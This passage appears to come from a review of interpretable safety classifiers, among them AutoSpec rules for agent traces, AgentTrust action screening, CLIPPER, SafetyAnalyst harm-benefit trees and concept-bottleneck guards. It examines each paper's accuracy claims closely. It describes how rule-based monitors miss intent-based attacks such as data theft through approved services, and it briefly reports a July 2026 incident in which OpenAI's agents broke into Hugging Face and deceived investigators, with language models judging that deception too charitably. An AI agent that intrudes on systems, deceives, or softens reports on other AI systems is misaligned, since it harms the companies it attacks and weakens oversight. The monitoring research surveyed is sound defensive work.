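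To find the useful predicates, AutoSpec relies on inductive logic programming (ILP), a type of machine learning that produces a logical formula. An ILP program receives positive examples, negative examples and known facts about each. It then looks for a formula that is true of every positive example and of no negative one. Here the positive examples are the unsafe traces that the rules missed, the negative examples are the false alarms, and the facts are the predicates that hold at each event. AutoSpec asks an existing solver, ILASP, for the formula with the fewest predicates, because a long formula could fit a handful of counterexamples by chance. For the second round, the paper gives these facts:

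| Trace | Network call | Reads credentials | External host | Package manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed theft | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| False alarm 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| False alarm 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

According to the paper, the solver returns "reads credentials and contacts an external host". "Reads credentials" alone would meet the stated criterion, since it is true of the theft and of neither false alarm. The longer rule is better because agents often have good reason to read credentials, but these three traces do not require it.

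The example has a second problem, which matters more to an auditor. The theft script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another, but AutoSpec evaluates a rule on one event at a time. If each predicate looks only at the current event, no event satisfies both conditions, and the new branch misses the trace that prompted it. A developer could fix this with a predicate for "has read credentials earlier in the session", since Ma and colleagues allow predicates to use history. But someone who reads only the rule would probably assume that it already covers the whole session.

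ILP only nominates predicates. AutoSpec then changes the rules through four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | A | A and B | Fewer false alarms |
| Add an exception | A | A and not B | Fewer false alarms |
| Add a branch | A | A or C | Fewer misses |
| Relax | A and B | A | Fewer misses |

Some candidates contain a single edit. Others combine an edit that narrows a rule with edits that broaden the set, since fixing a miss often creates new false alarms. AutoSpec scores every candidate on all the labelled traces and picks the one with the highest F1, breaking ties by precision, the number of remaining counterexamples and the number of rules. That candidate replaces the current rules if it scores higher than they do; otherwise, the program stops. It also stops once it reaches a target score or a set number of rounds.

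This acceptance test is based on the total, not on individual traces. An edit that corrects five verdicts and makes two correct ones wrong can pass, so negative flips occur here as they do when a developer retrains a network. Unlike CORELS, AutoSpec is not guaranteed to find the best possible rules, because it only moves from its current rules to a better neighbour.

### The scores and what lies behind them

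Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 traces of agents running Python code and 100 traces of simulated household robots. They compared it with the expert rules it started from and with a language model that received five safe and five unsafe traces in its prompt and then labelled others.

| Domain | Method | Unsafe traces missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Expert rules | 1 | 31 | 0.698 |
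| Code | Language-model classifier | 12 | 0 | 0.813 |
| Code | AutoSpec | 0 | 2 | 0.980 |
| Robots | Expert rules | 35 | 0 | 0.493 |
| Robots | Language-model classifier | 4 | 9 | 0.881 |
| Robots | AutoSpec | 3 | 4 | 0.933 |

The expert rules were too broad for code and far too narrow for robots, and AutoSpec corrected both faults. Much of the gain came from ILP. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a simpler ranking of predicates, the final F1 on the traces used for revision dropped from 0.98 to 0.20 for code and from 0.93 to 0.76 for robots. The code runs in that comparison started from a rule that flagged nothing, which made the task harder than revising real expert rules.

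It is less clear whether the rules beat the language model. The classifier was given ten examples, while AutoSpec could learn from every trace set aside for revision. AutoSpec also selects its rules by F1, the measure in the table, and nobody tuned the classifier for F1. On code, the classifier had no false alarms and 12 misses, which suggests that it was too lenient. A stricter prompt might have caught more. Ma and colleagues do not claim that AutoSpec is better than every language-model classifier.

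The published figures also raise doubts about the test sets. Under the stated protocol, AutoSpec revises its rules on one part of the data, and the table reports results on a separate part. On robots, however, AutoSpec's three misses and recall of 0.942 imply 52 unsafe traces in the test set, as do the figures for the classifier and the expert rules. The whole robot dataset has only 52 unsafe traces, which leaves none for revising the rules. On code, the figures for the classifier and the expert rules fit a test set with 38 unsafe traces, but AutoSpec's two false alarms and precision of 0.960 fit one with 48. With 38, its F1 would be 0.974, slightly below the reported 0.980. That score and AutoSpec's 0.933 on robots also appear elsewhere in the paper as results on the traces used for revision, so the table can't count as evidence about unseen behaviour.

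A separate experiment gives better evidence. AutoSpec learned rules from a random 70% of the traces, and Ma and colleagues tested them on the other 30%. F1 was 0.957 on new code tasks and 0.842 on new robot tasks. The robot score is consistent with 16 unsafe traces caught, 2 missed and 4 false alarms among 30 traces, and one more miss would lower it to 0.81. The rules' 0.842 is below the classifier's 0.881, but the classifier was scored on a different set of traces, so comparing these scores does not show which method is better on new tasks.

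The results also depend on how the researchers built the data. They took the unsafe code traces from a public benchmark and had another language model generate the safe ones, with instructions to mirror the unsafe categories while avoiding anything that would trigger the security predicates. The rules used to separate the two groups were made of those same predicates. The instructions did not work perfectly, since the expert rules still raised 31 false alarms, but real users have no reason to avoid the predicates. The code traces also averaged only 1.4 events, so they hardly tested whether rules can recognise harm that builds up over a session.

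Much of the judgement is in the hand-written predicates. To write "near a danger zone", someone had to decide which objects are dangerous and how near is too near, so an auditor who wants to verify a verdict has to read the predicate's code as well as the rule. This is feasible with about 20 predicates. A counterexample that no edit to the rule can fix shows the developer where the predicate library lacks a distinction, but AutoSpec can't invent the missing predicate.

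### Rules on less familiar actions

Rules can do badly on cases their author didn't anticipate. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a system that screens agents' shell commands, cloud operations and other tool calls. Hand-written rules were 95.4% accurate on an independent set of 630 actions that resembled the development data. Their accuracy fell to 48.1% on a more realistic set made up mainly of attacks that depend on intent, where four language models acting as judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

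Yang explains the gap by distinguishing threats with a fixed signature from threats that depend on intent. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous wherever it appears. A command that uploads a file may send usage statistics to a developer or stolen data to an attacker, and a text pattern that blocks the malicious upload also blocks the legitimate one. Yang then added more rules for cloud services. Accuracy on the realistic set rose from 48% to 56%, but did not change for database threats (29%), supply-chain threats (50%) or monitoring commands (59%).

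Yang concludes from this that no amount of rule-writing can close the gap. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, since it tested one person's rules over surface patterns. A predicate such as "contacts an external host" already checks the destination and could separate many uploads from thefts, though it would still fail against an attacker who sends the data through an approved service. Yang did not test rules learned from labelled traces, so the study does not measure how AutoSpec would have performed. The study is also a single-author preprint that used curated data rather than live traffic.

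In an earlier version of the system, sending every action to the language-model judge lowered accuracy to 88.0% and raised the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. Yang got the best results on the 630 actions by keeping the rules and using the judge's decision only when its confidence was high. This reduced the share of missed threats from 6.1% to 0.9% without increasing false positives. In a simulated stream of actions, the system also turned some of the judge's decisions into new rules, which reduced the share of actions sent to the judge from 50% to 44%. An auditor of such a system could recompute roughly half the verdicts from the rules but would have to rely on the language model for the rest.

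### What ten practitioners preferred

Ma and colleagues also asked ten practitioners which kind of classifier they would rather work with. Each had more than a year's experience building or deploying machine-learning systems. For each of four scenarios, they saw the trace, the correct label and each method's explanation for its decision, and rated both methods from 1 to 5.

| Question | AutoSpec rules | Language-model classifier |
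|---|---|---|
| How easy is the decision to understand? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy is the method to modify? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Would you trust it in production? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The gap was widest for modification. Participants could follow the language model's written reasons fairly well, but they doubted that they could correct the model by rewording the prompt, and one worried that a small change might accidentally unblock other dangerous calls. They proposed exact edits to the rules. AutoSpec's ratings were higher in 101 of the 120 comparisons and equal in the other 19.

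The study collected opinions about ease and trust and did not measure performance. The participants already had the correct label, so the study does not show whether readable rules help a reviewer notice a wrong verdict. They suggested changes but did not have to deal with the consequences, such as an exception that lets a new attack through. The 120 comparisons came from only ten people, so they are far from independent. Still, the participants strongly preferred rules for correcting an error without changing other verdicts.

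### Having a language model write the rules

AutoSpec depends on people to supply its predicates, which may be most of the work for free text. A language model can write the conditions instead. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) gives a language model a task description and labelled examples and has it write executable rules for classifying text. The model then revises the rules where they fail on held-out examples, and people can also comment on the rules. The finished rules classify text without the language model. RuleChef can also learn from the inputs and outputs of an existing classifier, though Rudin's objection to simplified copies would apply to the result.

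Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, use the language model for a smaller task. Their program, CLIPPER, prompts it for one rule at a time and combines the rules through boosting. This older technique builds a classifier from many weak rules by concentrating on the cases that earlier rules got wrong. The method is easiest to follow with comments as the input.

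Every training comment starts with the same weight. In each round, CLIPPER draws a sample of up to 100 comments, with heavier ones more likely to appear, and asks the language model for a short Python function that is true of some cluster of harmful comments. The program then runs the function on the whole training set. Let *p* be the total weight of the harmful comments the function covers and *q* the total weight of the harmless ones. The rule's confidence is

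α = ½ ln((*p* + ε) / (*q* + ε)),

where ε is a small constant, 1/(2*n*) for *n* training comments, that prevents division by zero. If there are 1,000 comments, *p* is 0.20 and *q* is 0.02, then α is 1.14. CLIPPER divides the weight of each covered harmful comment by e^1.14, or about 3.1, and multiplies the weight of each covered harmless comment by the same number. Both groups now carry about 0.06, so the same rule would be worthless in the next round. After rescaling, the harmful comments that the rule missed weigh more than before and are more likely to reach the language model. If a proposed rule does no better than giving every comment the same label, CLIPPER rejects it and adjusts a default score instead.

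To classify a new comment, the program adds the confidences of all matching rules to the default score and labels the comment harmful if the total is above zero. With a default of −0.9 and two matching rules worth 1.14 and 0.40, the total is 0.64. Other rules add nothing, so the record of a verdict is a few short functions and their confidences. The finished rule set is small, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the configuration, although each rule is a Python function that can contain several conditions.

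Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER and HS-Tree. SLIPPER, a 1999 method, uses the same boosting procedure as CLIPPER but finds its rules by searching over the presence of single words. HS-Tree learns decision trees. The table gives test errors, in percent, after training on 750 examples.

| Dataset | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | HS-Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
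| Spam in YouTube comments | 8.3 | 34.0 | 6.6 |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 19.2 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| IMDb reviews, positive or negative | 24.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 19.6 | 28.8 | 27.4 |

CLIPPER could use patterns in the raw text, which the other two could not. Even when Kumar and colleagues restricted it to single words, its average error was 16.4%, against 26.0% for SLIPPER. They attribute the advantage to what the language model learned in training. For example, given one bad review containing "dreadful", the model can add "awful" to the rule without needing a review that contains it. To test this idea, they replaced all column and category names in tables of data with meaningless codes, and the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The text datasets are old enough to have been in the model's training data, so Kumar and colleagues also tried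 one with labels published after training ended. On that dataset, CLIPPER had an error of 6.9% and SLIPPER 8.4%.

Asking the language model for one rule at a time also helped. On the tables, with 1,200 training examples, this gave an error of 22.4%, compared with 24.8% when the model wrote the complete classifier all at once. On five types of bank enquiry, with 200 training examples, CLIPPER had an error of 8.0% and RuleChef 39.7%, largely because RuleChef's rules matched only about half of the enquiries. Kumar and colleagues ran both systems, but they used RuleChef's own script and settings. The language model's advantage shrinks with more training data. With 2,000 examples, SLIPPER, which searches the full tables, had the lowest error of the rule learners.

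Unlike a language model's verdicts, the rules can be checked by reading them. In a medical task, one CLIPPER rule identifies a patient's sex by looking for "woman", "female" or "girl" in a note. A reader can see that it will misread "brought in by a woman who found him", though other rules may outvote it. Kumar and colleagues point to a case closer to harm classification. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Its researchers worked with AI agents to design simple text patterns for sorting the messages from OpenAI's agents. METR also noted that language models tended to describe the OpenAI agents' reasoning and deception too charitably. A pattern written by such a model may leave out incriminating phrases, but an investigator can read the pattern and add them.

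None of CLIPPER's datasets concerns harmful content. The closest are the two spam collections and COMPAS. On COMPAS, with 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's best version had an error of 31.8%, compared with 34.8% for CORELS. Spam is repetitive, so a few patterns can catch much of it. Threats and harassment depend more on context, as does the sentiment of a review, and CLIPPER misclassified roughly one sentence in five on Amazon and Yelp and one in four on IMDb. The experiments compared CLIPPER with rule learners, tree learners, small ensembles of them and coding agents that write rules. The results therefore show a better way to learn rules, but not how much accuracy a platform would lose by choosing such rules over a neural classifier.

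### Limiting how much an auditor has to read

A model can be impossible to follow even when each of its rules is readable. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) gives an example from RuleFit, a method that adds up weighted rules. In a model that classifies crabs, two rules about the same measurements covered almost the same 38 crabs, but one had a weight of −1.23 and the other +0.17. A reader can't tell from either rule alone how the model treats those crabs. Boosted tree ensembles, which are among the most accurate models for tabular data, are much harder to follow. Such a model may contain 200 small decision trees, and a single variable could appear in 30 of them with 15 different cut-offs.

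Krishnamoorthy's remedy is source disjointness, which means that no two trees may use the same original variable. For example, a platform might record each account's age, past reports and messages per hour. The method first builds candidate columns from these variables, including yes-or-no patterns and products that involve up to two variables. It then grows shallow trees one after another. If the first tree uses past reports, later trees may not use that variable or any column derived from it. Each tree sorts an account into one of its leaves. Finally, the method fits a single weighted sum over all the leaves and the leftover columns, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The reason for a verdict is then one leaf per tree plus the leftover columns that apply.

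Before training starts, the developer can also limit how much an auditor will have to read. A limit of 10 trees, 12 leaves per tree and 8 conditions per leaf allows at most 960 conditions in the trees, though the auditor also has to read the leftover columns. In practice the models were much smaller. Krishnamoorthy tested them on twelve mostly clinical datasets against three opaque tree ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM and random forests) and two interpretable methods. One of the interpretable methods was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each variable and for some pairs of variables.

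| Model | Mean AUROC | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions behind one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-disjoint trees | 0.830 | 72 | 30 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 | 78 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 | 279 |
| LightGBM | 0.836 | 3,244 | 318 |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 | 342 |
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 | 29 |

The average loss of accuracy against the opaque ensembles is small, at most 0.008, though XGBoost did better on eleven of the twelve datasets and tied on the other. The most accurate model was the EBM, which is interpretable, and this fits Rudin's claim about structured data. Much of the EBM's huge count of conditions comes from a single dataset with 178 variables, and its median is 514, compared with 37 for the source-disjoint trees. The count also includes every step of a curve as a separate condition, though a person would read the curve as one graph. For someone who reviews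 single verdicts, the EBM is just as short.

The standard version of the method does not fully separate the variables in its trees from those in its leftover columns. One of Krishnamoorthy's formal results states that no leftover column uses a variable that belongs to a tree. However, the description of the experiments says that leftover columns may share variables with trees and with each other. The published algorithm also allows this, because it excludes the columns that a tree used but not other columns built from the same variables. On the invented platform, past reports could therefore affect a verdict through a tree and again through the product of past reports and messages per hour. A strict version prevents this but lowers AUROC from 0.830 to 0.813. An auditor needs the strict version to say exactly how much past reports contributed.

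Even then, a rule's contribution is specific to one of many possible models. When Krishnamoorthy trained the method on different parts of a breast cancer dataset, it produced hundreds of pairs of rules that picked out nearly the same patients using different measurements, such as the radius of a tumour's cell nuclei in one rule and their perimeter in the other. These measurements rise and fall together, so the choice between them was nearly arbitrary.

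Krishnamoorthy included no harm data and ran no study with human reviewers. Krishnamoorthy also notes that the number of conditions does not measure how hard they are to understand. The method starts from a finished table, and comments do not come in that form.

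## Opaque features with an interpretable final step

A neural network can turn text into the kind of table that Krishnamoorthy's method needs. The network scores each text on named features, or concepts, such as "derogatory", and a small, readable model makes a decision from those scores. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck if the text can affect the decision only through the concepts. An auditor can then recompute the decision from the concept scores, but the network that produced the scores is as opaque as any other.

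### From a prompt to a harm-benefit tree

*SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model that judges a prompt by what could happen if a chatbot answered it. A language model builds a "harm-benefit tree" for the prompt. It first lists everyone an answer might affect, the actions that could harm or benefit each of these stakeholders, and the possible effects of each action, such as injury, financial loss or better access to information. It then labels each effect with a likelihood, an extent, and whether it would be immediate or delayed. Likelihood is "low" below 30%, "high" above 70% and "medium" in between. Extent runs from "minor" through "significant" and "substantial" to "major".

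Li and colleagues had five large language models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write trees for 18,901 prompts. They then trained two copies of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these trees, one to write the harms and the other the benefits. They also paired each of 13,838 jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past safeguards, with the tree of its plain version, so that the small models would learn to treat both versions alike.

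The final step never sees the prompt. It gives each effect in the tree a number and adds the numbers up:

H = Σ W_action · W_likelihood · W_extent · γ

W_action is the weight for the category of harmful action, such as privacy or deception, and γ combines a discount for later effects with a discount for benefits. For every benefit, W_action is −1, so benefits lower the score. The prompt counts as unsafe if H is above zero. The formula has 28 weights to learn:

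| What the weights describe | Number |
|---|---|
| Categories of harmful action | 16 |
| Likelihood of harms | 2 |
| Extent of harms | 3 |
| Likelihood and extent of benefits | 5 |
| Discounts for later effects and for benefits | 2 |

For harms, "high" likelihood has a fixed weight of 1, so the three levels of likelihood need only two other weights. "Major", one of the four extents, also has a fixed weight of 1.

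Li and colleagues fitted the weights on 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset. They minimised log loss with H as the score, and kept every weight between 0 and 1. This cap prevents the unlimited weight growth that makes a network overconfident once it has separated its training data. F1 was 88.8% on 300 further prompts from the same dataset. It rose to 91.8% with trees written by GPT-4o and weights fitted to those trees.

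### Scoring a small tree by hand

Suppose a user asks how to find out where a referee lives, and the language model writes a tree with five immediate effects. In this invented example, privacy has a weight of 0.30 and violence 0.60. The discount on benefits, 0.0759, follows the paper. So does the value for a medium likelihood, which counts a third as much as a high one, as in a case that Li and colleagues work through. A low likelihood counts 0.01, and every extent above "minor" counts 1.

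| Stakeholder | Effect | Likelihood | Extent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referee | Lasting fear (privacy) | High | Significant | +0.300 |
| Referee | Injury (violence) | Low | Major | +0.006 |
| Referee's family | Lasting fear (privacy) | Medium | Significant | +0.100 |
| User | Learns how public records work | High | Significant | −0.076 |
| Football league | Learns to protect addresses | High | Substantial | −0.076 |

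The total is 0.254, so the prompt counts as unsafe. A reader can also calculate what would reverse this verdict. Without the first row, the total would be −0.046 and the prompt would count as safe. An operator who values open information could also get a safe verdict by raising the discount factor for benefits from 0.0759 to above 0.203.

### What the weights reveal

The possible injury is the gravest effect in the example, but it adds almost nothing to the score. The fitted weight for low-likelihood effects is also close to zero. "Low" covers everything below 30%, so a one-in-four chance of a death barely changes the score. For extent, minor harms get no weight and all others get the same weight, so a harm people can reverse with effort counts as much as a catastrophe.

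A benefit counts for 7.59% of a comparable harm. If the harm belongs to a category with the full weight of 1, it takes 14 equally likely benefits to outweigh it. Li and colleagues suspect that the WildJailbreak labels did not take enough account of helpfulness. Defamation has the highest category weight, ahead of child harm and self-harm, an order that few policy writers would endorse. This order may depend on a small number of prompts, since only 250 harmful prompts were used to determine 16 category weights. When categories tend to appear in the same trees, it is also hard to tell which of them deserves the weight, just as tumour radius and perimeter were nearly interchangeable in Krishnamoorthy's rules.

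An operator who disagrees with a weight can change it and, as with an edited rule list, review every stored verdict that flips. This works only for distinctions that the formula contains. Li and colleagues suggest that a business could raise the weight for financial loss, but the business would have to add that weight first, because none of the existing 28 is for a type of effect.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In its published example, the prompt "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" scores −0.05 and counts as safe, and the three largest benefits each lower the score by 0.13. But with a discount of 0.0759, a benefit can lower the score by at most 0.076. Either the discount or the contributions must be wrong or come from a different set of weights.

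### What the tree leaves unexplained

The tree fully determines the score, so it is a faithful account of the last step. But the record does not show why the language model wrote that tree. When Li and colleagues tested a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants under 12 months, the tree left out the physical harm to the infants. A reader who knows that honey is dangerous at that age can spot the omission but cannot see its cause, and changing the 28 weights would not add the missing harm. A user also cannot tell from the tree how to rephrase a refused prompt, because a new wording leads to a new tree.

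Many entries in the trees are also doubtful. Li and colleagues asked 126 people to rate a sample of them. For the trees written by the small models, the raters found 76.5% of the stakeholders plausible, but only 54.4% of the harmful effects and 56.1% of the benefits. If so many predictions are unconvincing, the good overall accuracy must come partly from something other than the quality of each prediction.

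The number of entries may partly explain how the score separates harmful prompts from benign ones. Multiplying the published averages gives roughly 210 harmful effects for a harmful prompt and 90 for a benign one, while the number of benefits hardly differs. Because the score is a sum, a longer list of harms raises it even if each harm is dubious. Listing "businesses" and "companies" as separate stakeholders counts the same loss twice. An auditor could test how much this matters by checking how well the number of harms alone predicts the label. The length is also a practical problem, because fully verifying one verdict requires reading several hundred entries.

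### How the accuracy compares

Li and colleagues report an average F1 of 81.2% for SafetyAnalyst on public benchmarks. WildGuard, the best existing moderation system, reached 71.7%, and GPT-4, with no special training for the task, reached 81.6%.

| Benchmark | Prompts | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
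| WildGuardTest, plain | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |

The average weights each benchmark by its size, so SORRY-Bench makes up 55% of it. WildGuard did better in four of the six rows, and would lead by 87.0% to 86.6% if every row counted equally. WildGuard was weaker on SORRY-Bench partly because it failed on some prompts in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil. SafetyAnalyst was the most robust system against prompts that use persuasion, such as a false appeal to expert opinion.

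Only WildGuardTest contains both safe and unsafe prompts. The other benchmarks, which make up about 90% of all the prompts, contain only unsafe ones, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. On WildGuardTest, where false alarms lower the score, SafetyAnalyst was slightly behind WildGuard on plain prompts and almost six points behind on adversarial ones. It is also slower, taking 6.12 seconds per prompt compared with 0.22 for WildGuard, although running its harm and benefit models in parallel would halve the time.

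When Li and colleagues shuffled the likelihood labels, F1 on the plain WildGuardTest prompts fell from 90.9% to 82.0%. Shuffling the extent labels or the immediacy labels lowered it by less than half a point. The language model could probably leave out both sets of labels with little effect on these verdicts, and the record would be shorter.

### Adjectives as columns

A simpler table has one column per adjective. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, worked with social scientists on a list of adjectives that describe hate speech and counter speech (speech that opposes hate). For each adjective, they ask a language model whether it describes the text and record the probability that the model's first token is some form of "yes". If that probability is 0.8 for "derogatory", the column contains 0.8. The same model gives the same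 number every time, unlike its written answer, which can vary from one run to the next.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues' own classifier, SCBM, first multiplies each adjective's score by a learned relevance between 0 and 1, which depends on all the other scores. A small neural network then makes the decision. They call this fully transparent, but it has about 76,000 learned parameters and a hidden layer, so a person could not follow it as they would a weighted sum. They also trained ordinary logistic regression on the same adjective scores, which gives one weight per adjective for each label. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, using adjective scores from Llama 3.1.

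| Task | Logistic regression, conventional text features | Logistic regression, adjectives | SCBM | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or other (German) | 0.586 | 0.777 | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| Open or covert trolling | 0.556 | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.680 |
| Hate, neutral or counter-hate | 0.413 | 0.577 | 0.581 | 0.572 |
| Seven types of counter speech | 0.322 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.746 |
| Counter speech or not | 0.693 | 0.723 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
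| Average | 0.514 | 0.670 | 0.685 | 0.713 |

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large, an opaque language model, on each task. The plain weighted sum over adjectives came within one point of it on the three tasks about offensive, trolling or hateful content, but fell further behind on the two tasks about counter speech. Logistic regression also averaged almost 16 points higher with the adjectives than with conventional text features, so a readable final step can be accurate on text if an earlier step has already extracted most of the relevant meaning.

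The choice of language model can matter more than the final step. On the trolling task, logistic regression scored 0.671 with adjective scores from Llama 3.1 and 0.356 with scores from the older Llama 2. An auditor who approved the regression weights would have to repeat the work whenever the operator replaced the language model, because the same adjectives would then receive different scores.

Individual weights are hard to interpret because many of the adjectives overlap. In 100 offensive German posts, the ten highest-scoring adjectives included "pejorative", "devaluing", "degrading" and "derogatory". As with SafetyAnalyst's categories, training can divide the weight among such columns almost arbitrarily, so it is safer to look at the group as a whole before concluding that the model relies on "degrading" and not on "derogatory".

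Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also built a version that gives the final network both the adjectives and XLM-RoBERTa's internal representation of the text. Its average was 0.696, about one point above SCBM's. This version is no longer a bottleneck, because information can affect the verdict without passing through the adjectives.

### Letting the network choose its concepts

People had to write the adjectives and SafetyAnalyst's categories. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) have the network learn the concepts instead. They attach a small module to each layer of a language model. For toxicity, the module turns each token's activations into 40 numbers, and a gate between 0 and 1 can suppress any of them. The model takes a weighted average of these numbers over the comment's tokens, then combines the layers separately for each label, and its last step is a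 weighted sum.

The 40 numbers have no preset meanings. During training, penalties push the network to use few of them for any one comment and to avoid duplicates. Afterwards, two language models propose names for each number based on the texts that activate it most strongly, and a third model picks one.

Ranjbar and colleagues tested the design on a public set of online comments, with about 1.4 million for training. They compared it with the same language model, ModernBERT, trained without the bottleneck. The model without the bottleneck was more accurate. Its F1 for the main toxicity label was 71.6%, against 70.8% with the bottleneck. Its average F1 over six labels, which also include insults, threats and attacks on identity, was 59.4%, against 57.9%. These figures imply an average loss of about 1.6 points on the five more specific labels, about twice the loss on the main one.

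The published toxicity scores do not show which of the five had the largest loss. Ranjbar and colleagues give a breakdown for a different task, in which the model labels short online comments using a set of 28 emotions. On that task, the loss depended strongly on how common the emotion was.

| Test examples of the emotion | Number of emotions | F1 points lost, trained together | F1 points lost, language model trained first |
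|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 8 | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| 100–249 | 12 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| 250–499 | 6 | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| 500 or more | 2 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

F1 fell from 0.492 to 0.290 for embarrassment, which had 37 test examples, but rose slightly from 0.483 to 0.492 for disgust, which had 123. The scores for the rarest emotions are unreliable, as grief had only six examples. The last column shows an approach that takes less computation. Ranjbar and colleagues first trained the language model on the task, then froze it and trained only the concept modules and the final step. This removed nearly all of the drop in F1 except on rare emotions. If harm labels behave in the same way, F1 would drop most on rare kinds of harm, which would barely affect a platform's overall F1.

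Concepts can help diagnose a mistake. The toxicity model gave "What a load of rubbish!" a toxicity probability of 93%, although its label was non-toxic. The concepts behind the score concerned negative or dismissive language, which suggests the model does not distinguish contempt for an idea from an attack on a person.

The names are less reliable than this example suggests. Ranjbar and colleagues had language models check the names of 100 toxicity concepts against the texts that activate them, and the models accepted 62% of the names under strict criteria. One concept's name included "Negative Moral Character", but several of the texts that activated it expressed thanks. Another's name mentioned anti-Muslim sentiment, but the concept responded mostly to crude sexual language.

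### When a score carries more than its name

A concept can mislead because its name is badly chosen or because of concept leakage, in which its score carries information that the name does not state. Suppose labellers flagged comments about a certain nationality too often. To match the labels, a network could learn to score "insult" at 0.55 for comments that mention the nationality and 0.45 for otherwise identical ones. If the final step flags anything above 0.5, mentioning the nationality determines whether such a comment is flagged, but the record shows only an insult score of 0.55.

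The risk is greatest when developers train the concepts and the verdict together, as in Gated Concept Adapters, because training then rewards any signal in a concept's column that improves the verdict, even one unrelated to the concept. The language model that produces the adjective scores is not trained on the hate-speech labels, which removes that pressure, but it may still be more likely to answer "yes" to "defamatory" when a text is hostile in some other way. SafetyAnalyst uses a few coarse levels instead of continuous scores, so each entry can carry less extra information, but the length of the tree can still carry information that is not in any entry.

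An auditor can test for leakage by intervening on either side of the bottleneck. On the input side, the auditor replaces the nationality in the comment and checks whether the "insult" score stays the same. On the output side, the auditor overwrites a concept score with the value they think correct and reruns the final step. If a comment's only fault is an insult, and the verdict is still "harmful" after "insult" is set to zero, other concepts must contain the same information. The auditor can also round all scores to yes or no. A large drop in accuracy means that the verdict relied on finer differences, which may be leaked information or just the difference between a mild insult and a severe one.

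Ranjbar and colleagues ran a related test on comments that the model had correctly flagged as toxic. Setting the concepts that contributed most to the score to zero lowered the predicted probability by 35 percentage points on average, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen concepts lowered it by 0.3 points. This shows that the final step uses the concepts with the largest contributions. But a large gap is easy to get here, because ten concepts carried 96% of the total activation and most randomly chosen concepts were therefore inactive. On the emotion task, the gap was even larger for a model trained without any of the penalties for tidy concepts. Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures reliance on a concept and does not show that the concept has a clean meaning.

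Ranjbar and colleagues also swapped identity terms in comments, which is closer to a test for leakage. The swaps moved the toxicity score by 0.45 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 61%. All of that effect passes through the concepts, so the concepts must respond to which group a comment mentions. They then froze the model and trained a small set of multipliers, one for each pair of concept and label, along with a slight adjustment to each label's baseline. This nearly halved the shift, to 0.24, without retraining the language model. The model also became better at ranking harmless comments about identity groups below toxic comments that mention none. But it became worse at ranking toxic comments about those groups above harmless comments on other subjects, and F1 on the main label fell by about one point.

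### Logical rules over internal features

Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, take their concepts from a sparse autoencoder and use logical rules for the final step. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model, while it processed 1,500 harmful prompts. Only 473 of the autoencoder's 8,192 features were notably active, and 339 of these responded to punctuation, common words or stock phrases. One, for example, responded to the word "here" in an opening that every prompt shared. The remaining 134 features had a recognisable theme, such as crime or evading the police.

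A feature "fires" on a token if its activation exceeds a threshold, and a rule combines these firings. Aswal and Hudelot tested several rules on 250 harmful and 250 safe prompts, all reworded as indirect questions.

| Block the prompt if … | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| all 134 features fire somewhere in it | 0% | 0% |
| any one feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| at least 8 features fire across the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
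| at least 8 features fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| *Comparison:* Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.2% | 0% |

The best rule has an F1 of 78.6%, against 56.3% for Llama Guard, an opaque guard model of similar size. These scores don't show that Llama Guard blocked no safe prompts, while the rule blocked more than one in five, which few chatbot operators would accept. Aswal and Hudelot tried many thresholds and reported the best setting for each rule, so the rates are probably optimistic unless they chose the settings on separate prompts.

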